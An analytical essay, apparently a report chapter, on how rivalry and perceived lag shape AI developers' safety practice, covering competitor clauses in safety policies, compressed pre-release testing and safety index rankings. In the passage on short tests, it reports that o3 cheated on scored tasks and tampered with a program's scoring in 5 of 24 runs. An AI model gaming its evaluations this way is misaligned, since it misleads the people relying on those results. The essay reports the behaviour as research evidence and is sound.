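The declining state does better by fighting now than by waiting, although a lasting agreement to split the territory 65 to 35 would leave both states better off than war. The rising state could offer that split today, but nothing would stop it from demanding more once it was stronger. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. In this simple version, the declining state attacks if the bargaining power it expects to lose, here 30, is greater than the combined cost of war, here 20. If war cost each state 20 rather than 10, the declining state would wait.

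A mistaken forecast has the same effect as a correct one. The declining state would attack if it believed its chance of winning would fall to 40 percent, even if the chance would really have fallen only to 60 percent and it could have secured up to 70 by waiting.

Statistical studies cannot directly measure leaders' forecasts of shifts in power. *Commitment Problems*, an online textbook chapter, describes the usual approach, in which researchers examine pairs of states year by year to see whether disputes are more common before a shift in power. They use the actual shift as a proxy for what leaders expected, but leaders may have foreseen a change that never came or missed one that did. War can also cause the shift by destroying one side's economy, so a correlation may reflect war's effect on power.

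*Power transition* theory says that war is likely when a rising state catches up with a dominant one and is also dissatisfied. According to Levy, researchers have found dissatisfaction so hard to measure that they have mostly concentrated on power. Their results therefore provide more evidence about lag than about grievance.

Levy and Andrew Greve studied both status grievance and the military gap in Japan's 1894 war against China. Japan resented China's leading position in East Asia and wanted Western states to recognise it as a great power. It did not go to war in several earlier crises, and fought only after it had caught up with China militarily. If this reading is right, grievance gave Japan a reason to fight, but the closing gap determined the timing. This is only one case, and Japan also had economic and security reasons for wanting to end China's control over Korea.

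Losing standing may also raise the risk of conflict. In nearly 200 years of dispute records, states were more likely to start conflicts when their ties within several diplomatic communities were weakening. Unlike Renshon's measure, this one allows for a state belonging to more than one community. But a state may lose diplomatic ties because others already expect it to behave aggressively.

### Why the results do not measure AI safety

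These studies count wars, disputes and soldiers, none of which measures safety practice. A government can arm quickly and still test its weapons carefully, as the United States showed when it delayed readying the first Minuteman missiles, or it can neglect testing in peacetime. At most, the studies make it more plausible that rivalry and a lack of recognition lead governments to take risks.

A comparable study of AI would have a small sample, because there are only a few frontier developers and their record covers only a few years. It would also face the selection problem that Gibler and colleagues describe. The public hears about released models and the accidents that follow, but seldom about a release that a company delayed because a test went badly. A list of releases and accidents could therefore make competition look more dangerous than it is, because it would omit cases where a company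 delayed a release despite competitive pressure.

Studying surprise releases by rivals could avoid some of these problems. A researcher could check whether a company spent less time testing models it was about to release when the surprise came than it spent testing similar models at quieter times. Since the company did not choose when its rival would act, a drop in testing time would be better evidence of haste than a general correlation between competition and accidents. It would still not show whether the company felt wronged or only feared losing customers.

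## Company safety rules that depend on rivals

Several frontier developers have published safety policies with *competitor clauses*, which make a company's obligations depend on what its rivals do or how far ahead of them it is. As evidence, these clauses have an advantage over the reasons leaders give after a decision, because companies wrote them before the situations they describe. But they show only what a company thinks it should do, or wants others to think it would do, and the company can usually rewrite them.

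### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global disaster was imminent, but not for a rival company merely being ahead. Even in such an emergency, Anthropic would have loosened its rules only in consultation with governments.

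The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, still tied safeguards to capability. If a model needed stronger protection than Anthropic could provide immediately, the company had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. But the exception was now much broader. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

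Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the general commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to doing alone. The two differ greatly for AI that can automate research. The recommendations call for a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use a stolen model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its safeguards and publish reports that an outside expert reviews.

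Anthropic changed its safety rules because it feared that careful developers would fall behind careless ones. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also presented the changes as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

The timing suggests another possible motive. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) stated on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. A company whose rules are about to become more demanding has a reason to change them whatever its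 rivals do. This evidence is only circumstantial. Anthropic probably began such a large rewrite well before February 10, and it published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6 anyway.

### What Anthropic promises when it is ahead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, contains its competitor clauses in an appendix that describes three scenarios. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a threshold for automating AI research.

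- *Anthropic in the lead.* Anthropic has developed such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it stops believing that it has "a significant lead".
- *Competitors have strong safety measures.* Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and will delay as needed until it can.
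- *General upleveling.* A competitor has introduced a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these commits Anthropic to delay if a close rival has weak safeguards. Yet Anthropic was worried about this situation when it rewrote the policy, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close rival makes the leader cut safety. Anthropic's delay when in the lead can also end as soon as a follower catches up, even if nobody has shown that the technology is safe. In contrast, firms in Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative pattern continue to hold back after the follower catches up.

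The policy does not define a "significant lead", and Anthropic itself judges whether it has one. The delay lasts only while Anthropic believes it has such a lead, so perceived lag could end the delay even if the measured gap stayed the same.

The standards of proof are also uneven. Anthropic needs clear evidence about its competitors before it has to delay, but it can stop delaying as soon as it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose it thought there was a 70 percent chance that no rival would have a comparable model within a year. It would probably be in the lead, but a 70 percent chance is hardly clear evidence, so the commitment to delay might never apply. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know which scenario it is in and will have to use its best judgement.

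Version 3.4 puts some checks on decisions that rely on comparisons with rivals. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risks are acceptable. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has powers over the board, must also approve the risk report. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high, the report must also compare the company's models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

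These checks are mostly internal. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

Anthropic can still pause for other reasons. Readers of version 3.0 found this unclear, so Anthropic added a clarifying sentence in April 2026. It now says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even outside the three scenarios. The appendix therefore sets a minimum, and the lack of a commitment to pause does not mean that Anthropic will race.

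### Whether Anthropic's threshold statement requires a delay

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company meets the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly caused in large part by automated research and likely to lead to even faster progress.

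Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a 3-fold increase in computing power and a 3-fold improvement in algorithms, or a 9-fold gain overall. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The company compares the faster pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help.

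Anthropic has revised the definition since February. Version 3.0 referred to a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In the July revision, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant because other sources of progress are slowing. Anthropic wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

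*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's November 10 filing with earlier documents. On November 2, Anthropic wrote that it might imminently meet the threshold. In the November 10 filing, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". But its November 9 report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, although Anthropic was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report covers a single model and the filing covers the company's research as a whole.

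METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. By November, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought it had been crossed, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

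The commitment to delay when in the lead has two conditions. The November statement is relevant to only one of them, that Anthropic must have a highly capable model or be about to develop one. This condition is probably met or close to being met, since the company expects its future models to bring the acceleration. But the filing doesn't specify a model or a date, so Anthropic could argue that such a model is not yet imminent.

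The other condition, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, is much harder to satisfy. The forecaster Peter Wildeford points out, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that developers keep their most powerful models to themselves. Anthropic would need good evidence about rivals' unreleased models and what they are about to build. The threshold statement therefore does not by itself require a delay. Whether a delay is required depends on the evidence about rivals, and Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

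In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic plans to use AI to drive the improvement of AI, and expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. So the capability that could oblige Anthropic to slow down is also one it thinks it needs to keep up with them. The commitment applies only if Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, so it does not apply if Anthropic believes rivals are close enough to overtake it.

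The threshold has some consequences that do not depend on rivals. If Anthropic concludes that a model crosses it, and omits important information from the public version of a risk report covering that model, an outside reviewer must examine the full text. Anthropic also plans to use AI to search its development logs for security threats and concerning behaviour, including behaviour by its own AI systems.

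Version 3.4 still appeared to be the current policy in mid-November. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. The company did not expect that it could safely let Claude design its successors without meaningful human oversight.

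### Clauses at other developers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 took almost the opposite approach. It started from a set of required safeguards and allowed the company to relax them if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI set four conditions:

- It had to confirm rigorously that the risk had really changed.
- It had to acknowledge publicly that it was making an adjustment.
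- It had to judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It had to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Under these conditions, falling behind did not by itself justify weaker safeguards at OpenAI, even if a careful rival pulled far ahead. OpenAI's requirements also stayed in place if it could not tell what a rival had done, whereas Anthropic has no commitment to delay if it cannot tell whether it leads.

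OpenAI's clause was weak because the least careful developer could pull the standard down. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI would still have been more protective than its rival after cutting its own to 4. The condition about overall risk might have prevented a cut that large, but OpenAI itself would have judged whether the condition was met. The company issued new rules on frontier risk in November 2026, so the 2025 clause is better evidence of what OpenAI thought then than of what it would do now.

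A looser clause in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 stated that some safeguards were much less valuable to society unless developers adopted them widely, and that Google's adoption might depend on whether others did the same. The clause gave no standard for deciding when others had done enough.

In Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, the most serious risk category covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, taking account of the tools already available. If a rival had already released a model that offered attackers the same help, Meta's model might no longer have been unique, so its risk rating could have fallen without any change to the model and without Meta having to announce an exception.

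xAI's Risk Management Framework, published in August 2025, weighed harms against benefits more generally. It suggested that a model with a high risk of misuse in cyberattacks might still be worth releasing if it helped defenders more than attackers. This reasoning applies whether or not a rival is ahead or careless, but a company that feared a rival might be more inclined to conclude that the benefits outweighed the harms.

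None of these clauses lets a company relax its safeguards over a grievance alone, such as a belief that a rival copied its models or received unfair government help. OpenAI's comes closest, since a developer that skips safeguards may gain an unfair advantage, but the clause depends on the danger rather than the unfairness.

### The case for conditional promises

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so one company's restraint may not reduce it. If that company pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

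The strength of this argument depends on the kind of danger. Criminals who want help making a weapon can use whichever capable model has the weakest protection, so one company's safeguards achieve little if an equally capable rival has none. But when the danger is losing control of an AI system, each company's system adds a separate chance of disaster. Suppose three developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if their safeguards are weak and a 1 percent chance if they are strong. If all three have weak safeguards, the total risk is about 14 percent. It falls to about 11 percent if one developer strengthens its safeguards and to about 3 percent if all three do.

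Joint action is much better in this example, but one company's precautions still do some good when a rival is careless. For loss of control, the argument for conditional rules therefore depends mainly on what a careful company would give up by slowing down. Losing influence over a dangerous technology could be serious, but the argument is much weaker if the company would lose only revenue or a few months' lead.

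### Misjudged rivals and weaker promises

A company may also be wrong about its rivals. Anthropic and METR had detailed private data on Anthropic's own progress and still could not be sure whether it had crossed the threshold in July. Anthropic knows much less about a competitor's unreleased models. American officials similarly had limited information about Soviet missiles during the missile gap.

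Defenders of competitor clauses can reply that good rules reduce this danger by requiring evidence and disclosure, as OpenAI's did. But outsiders also need enough information to check the company's judgement. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence behind the November determination. Anthropic made the redactions to avoid revealing information that could speed up other developers. A company that fears its rivals can therefore withhold some of the evidence the public needs to judge whether that fear is justified.

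Other companies might also copy the weaker promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. Anthropic thinks conditional commitments may instead help prevent an accidental race to the bottom, if developers show their safety work in ways that others can check.

If two companies each promise to maintain strong safeguards as long as the other does, they may both keep them or both cut corners, depending on what each expects of the other, as in Choi and colleagues' model. Both may cut corners without either having broken its promise. Such promises are therefore most useful when companies can see each other's safety practices.

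The sharpest dispute is over whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee concedes that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding than it was. On this view, stating openly that a commitment is conditional is better than misleading the public with a firm promise that the company would probably abandon under pressure.

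Mowshowitz replies in a second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. He sees flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle, but he still expects it to have some influence on what Anthropic does.

The warnings in earlier versions are a good defence against the charge that Anthropic broke the policy's formal terms, but a weaker one against the complaint about trust, because a pause commitment matters most when rivals are not pausing. A company also has some reason to keep a firm promise because dropping it in public is embarrassing. Under the new appendix, however, Anthropic can end a delay without breaking any promise if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

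## What developers did when a rival moved ahead

Press reports, court testimony and company documents give some idea of how companies have actually responded to rivals, as opposed to how they plan to respond in their safety policies. Most accounts of companies cutting corners come from anonymous employees, and most denials come from people paid to defend the company, so the most reliable details are the ones both sides accept.

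### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In December, Google's leaders declared a "code red", and the company moved staff from other departments onto AI products, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, one day before Microsoft planned to present a version of its Bing search engine that used ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Land. Victor reports in *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers told staff to work at "Bard speed". Bard opened to the public in March.

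Google was further behind in products than in technology. Fortune (2023) reported that Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model Google already had. ChatGPT mainly changed what Google was willing to release. Canadian HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot*, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, says the code red changed the company's appetite for risk. Leaders decided the public might forgive new products' flaws if Google called them "experiments".

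The disputed safety step is Google's internal review of Bard. Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI* says that employees criticised Bard in February in messages seen by thousands of colleagues, and that reviewers completed a risk assessment in March. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, overruled the assessment. Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard* says she made the decision with a group of senior leaders, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. A former employee quoted in Fox Business' *Former Google employee* alleged that Gennai edited the reviewers' responses before passing them to the leadership.

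In both accounts, reviewers objected and Google launched anyway. Leaders may have good reasons to reject a reviewer's advice, so overruling it doesn't by itself prove that the process failed. The process would have failed if the leaders never saw the full objections, but the only source for that claim is one unnamed person. It would also help to know how often Google had overruled such reviews before ChatGPT.

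Google's haste also led to a public mistake. In a promotional demonstration in February 2023, Bard made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors can punish a public mistake like this, but they rarely learn when a company has overruled a safety review.

### One week to test GPT-4o

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for a new model, GPT-4o. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of tests for catastrophic risks such as help with building biological weapons. According to a Washington Post story reprinted in the Sun Journal, OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Testers then compressed the evaluations into a single week, and one person said, "We basically failed at the process."

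OpenAI acknowledged that the tests took a week but denied cutting corners. A member of the preparedness team said the week was enough because staff had rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April, the team had also agreed with company leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI also held back some of the model's multimedia features for more safety work.

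The fallback is a good answer to the charge that the tests could not have changed anything, but a weaker answer to the complaint about time. OpenAI had warned its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test results and advises the leadership, that the group would have little time to analyse them. The same team member admitted that the timing was "squeezed", and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

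It is unclear whether a rival influenced this case. The Washington Post's sources blamed the launch date. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, the day before Google's annual developer conference, so it may have wanted to present first, but it was defending a strong position rather than catching up. William Saunders, an engineer who had resigned in February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates, so the practice seems to predate GPT-4o.

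### From months of testing to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine its next models. Sources cited in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that one tester called the change "reckless" and said this was the time for more caution.

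The known testing times do not all measure the same thing:

| Model | Release | Time | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | Safety testing as a whole |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week | Tests for catastrophic risks |
| o3 | April 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week | The time some testers had |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days | METR's tests of earlier versions |

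Comparing six months with one week therefore exaggerates the change, though it was probably still real. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI attributed the faster pace to automation, which is plausible for tests in which a model answers thousands of questions and another program marks the answers.

Automation is a less plausible explanation for faster testing when the tests need specialist data and outside experts, and it doesn't explain why a company would leave a test out. To find out how much a determined attacker could get from a model, testers may need to *fine-tune* it, or train it further on material about, say, biology. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model, gave a fine-tuning result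 for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that there was no standard requirement to fine-tune models for testing and that it documented its methods openly.

Testers also worked on unfinished versions of the models, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI said the tested versions were nearly identical to the ones it released.

Short tests can still find problems. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report published with the models, describes what METR found in its 15 days of testing. In about 1 percent of its attempts, o3 tried to get a high score by cheating. On a task to make a program run faster, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR didn't think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but warned that tests on a finished model can give outsiders only limited assurance.

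No one knows yet how much safety OpenAI lost by shortening the tests. Researchers could measure this by continuing to test a model for months after its release and counting the serious problems that testers missed in the first week. OpenAI promised after GPT-4o to allow more time for testing, but if the Financial Times was right, it kept that promise for less than a year.

### OpenAI after Gemini 3

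Altman declared a code red in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, and delayed OpenAI's advertising plans. He also told staff to pause work on AGI and on the Sora 2 video app, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Keegan summarises in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*. If the report is right, perceived lag sped up deployment of OpenAI's main product while slowing some of its more ambitious research.

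GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Kahn reports that business customers had been trying it for several weeks, so OpenAI must have largely finished it before the code red. The code red could have shortened only the last stage of testing, and there is no good evidence that it did. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo*, some employees reportedly asked for a later release so that they could improve the model. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.

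The "code red" was also less dramatic than the phrase suggests. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had declared several before, each time to focus staff on a single goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, and that he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's best model on several measures, so OpenAI had misjudged its customers rather than the technology. A company can redirect its staff much faster than a government can cancel a weapons programme. OpenAI seems to have planned to relax within weeks of learning of the smaller impact, whereas the United States kept building missiles for years after the missile gap disappeared.

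### Meta and xAI try to catch up

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and many developers found it disappointing. Two months later, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new "superintelligence" lab. Falling behind appears to have sped up Meta's spending.

Meta's safety practice nevertheless seems to have improved. The company rose from sixth to fourth place between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of leading companies by a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce catastrophic risks. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework, run more internal and external tests, and begun paying outsiders to report flaws that could lead to a catastrophe. Reviewers still found serious gaps. Meta had not disclosed its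 risk thresholds, its board had no stated power over releases, and it was enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism of the company.

Regulation may explain part of the improvement. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Askell and colleagues expected this kind of outside pressure to limit a race to the bottom.

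xAI went the other way. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, years after its main rivals had started, and it grew quickly. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one in August, the month in which it also issued its Risk Management Framework. In the 2026 index it fell from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no rule that linked a dangerous test result to a decision about release. They also criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including children.

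Meta and xAI were both trying to catch up, so lag alone cannot explain why one improved and the other got worse. xAI's new framework also shows why publishing a document is a poor measure of safety practice. One reviewer found some of its thresholds useful but "effectively non-binding", because no one was clearly responsible for enforcing them.

### Companies that began with a quarrel

Grievance is easier to find in the founding of AI companies than in their decisions about testing. In 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, accusing Altman and others of betraying its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in April 2026. Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Courthouse News reported that Musk spoke in a monotone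 for much of his testimony but became animated when he described his conversations with Page.

The same story also involves a perceived lag. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Musk's testimony that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI. Evidence submitted before the trial shows that he and Altman agreed that year to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would. This supports his claim that safety was one reason for founding OpenAI, but it doesn't show how much the insult mattered. Musk's lawsuit also gave him a reason to emphasise the noblest motives.

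In OpenAI's account, Musk resented losing control of a company that then succeeded without him. Altman testified that Musk had sought a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with his car company, Tesla, and wanted his children to inherit that control, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI five years later. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the court that Musk "didn't like that one bit" when ChatGPT became famous.

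OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The verdict concerned timing, so it does not settle which account is right.

The trial also produced evidence that a founder who complains about a rival's carelessness may be in a hurry himself. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, testified that he had once called Musk's rushed timeline reckless, and that Musk had called him a jackass in reply. Achiam's colleagues, including Dario Amodei, later gave him a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety", according to The American Bazaar (2026). Musk's lawyers questioned Achiam about his financial interest in OpenAI, the company Musk was suing. But Musk himself acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company, after telling the jury that AI must be kept away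 from people trying to profit from it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He agreed that this carried "some safety risk", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you trust. He has said the group believed especially strongly that larger models would keep improving and that these models would also need safety work. His account sounds more like a loss of trust than a complaint about an unfair rival, although founders have an interest in describing their departure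 this way.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with someone who distrusted the people leading AI at the time. Their safety records now differ widely, with Anthropic first in the index and xAI seventh, so a founding quarrel doesn't reliably predict how careful a company will be. But each quarrel added a competitor. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, dividing the same resources among more firms makes them favour speed. If that applies here, these founders may have intensified the race even if they wanted to make AI safer. The effect could be smaller if some of them would otherwise have worked just as hard for an existing company.

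### Whether companies further behind score worse

The AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison across companies. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses evidence collected up to June 3. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains, such as risk assessment, governance and current harms. Seven outside experts gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best, judging for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

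The table compares overall scores from July 2026 with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July. It also gives the 2026 domain grades for risk assessment, which covers the tests companies ran, and current harms, which covers their models' results on safety benchmarks and the harm those models reportedly caused.

| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms |
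| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | F | F |

The three companies with the strongest models also have the three highest scores. DeepSeek, which had no model among the top ten when the institute chose which companies to score, has the second-lowest score. This seems to support the idea that companies further behind are less careful.

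Several companies don't fit this pattern. OpenAI still scored higher on safety than Google DeepMind after Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's best model. Meta is well behind the leaders but improved. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers, failed risk assessment but did better than Meta on current harms. Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than the United States.

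The pattern among the other companies may have little to do with lag. Leading developers have more money for safety teams, and a good reputation for safety may help a company get ahead by attracting customers and researchers. The index also rewards openness, for example by counting whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, so a careful company that lags behind would score badly if it were secretive.

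Changes over time are better evidence than rankings because they compare each company with itself. All seven companies rated in both years were under competitive pressure, and six of them improved at least slightly. Most of the changes are too small to mean much, since the indicators and the panel also changed, but xAI's score fell by almost half. xAI also declined for the first time to answer the survey, which may explain part of the drop.

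OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026, a period that includes most of its code red. But its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+, so the index gives no real sign that the emergency harmed safety.

Companies near the front, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have also retreated from earlier commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous, and so has Meta. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system eroding before governments have put a lasting alternative in place. OpenAI also told the institute that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. It was the only company to disclose this, so others may do the same or worse.

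### Other reasons to hurry

A company may hurry after a rival's release mainly because it fears losing money. Keegan suggests that Altman feared losing the revenue OpenAI needed to pay for about $1.4 trillion in deals. Such commitments make losing even a few customers more frightening, so two companies that are equally far behind could react very differently. Investors add to the pressure when they fund a rival. Google hurried to announce Bard when OpenAI had $10 billion of new money from Microsoft.

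A desire for revenue could also weaken safety, even without a rival. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the risks to test for under its framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni wondered whether the company was simply chasing revenue. But another researcher, who did not work for OpenAI, told Fortune that persuasion was hard to measure before release and that terms of use were a reasonable way to deal with it. Dropping a test that doesn't work may reduce safety only a little, even if it also saves the company time.

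Leading companies have their own reasons to hurry. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, testified at the Musk trial that whichever company developed AGI first would gain a very big and growing advantage, according to ABC News. That belief may be why OpenAI rushed GPT-4o from a strong position. The weightlifters in Genakos and Pagliero's study, by contrast, took the least risk when they were leading, perhaps because a lead in one competition doesn't make the next one easier to win.

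The fall in testing time could come from competition, revenue or automation, all of which have increased since OpenAI began testing GPT-4. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT then and had no mass-market product to defend. Developers also release models much more often, which makes testing times harder to interpret. A company that issues a slightly better model every month can reuse most of its earlier tests and concentrate on what has changed, so less time per model need not mean less safety. This argument is weaker for a model that improves more than expected. METR found that o3 had exceeded its projections from earlier trends, and o3 was one of the models that some testers had only days to examine.

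## Government and military AI rules changed for fear of falling behind

In 2025 and 2026, American and European leaders repealed, loosened or postponed several AI rules, often citing the danger of falling behind. Some of the changes in the US military directly affect testing. Governments usually give reasons when they change a rule, so outsiders can compare the stated reason with the date of the decision and what changed afterwards.

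### The repeal and the DeepSeek shock

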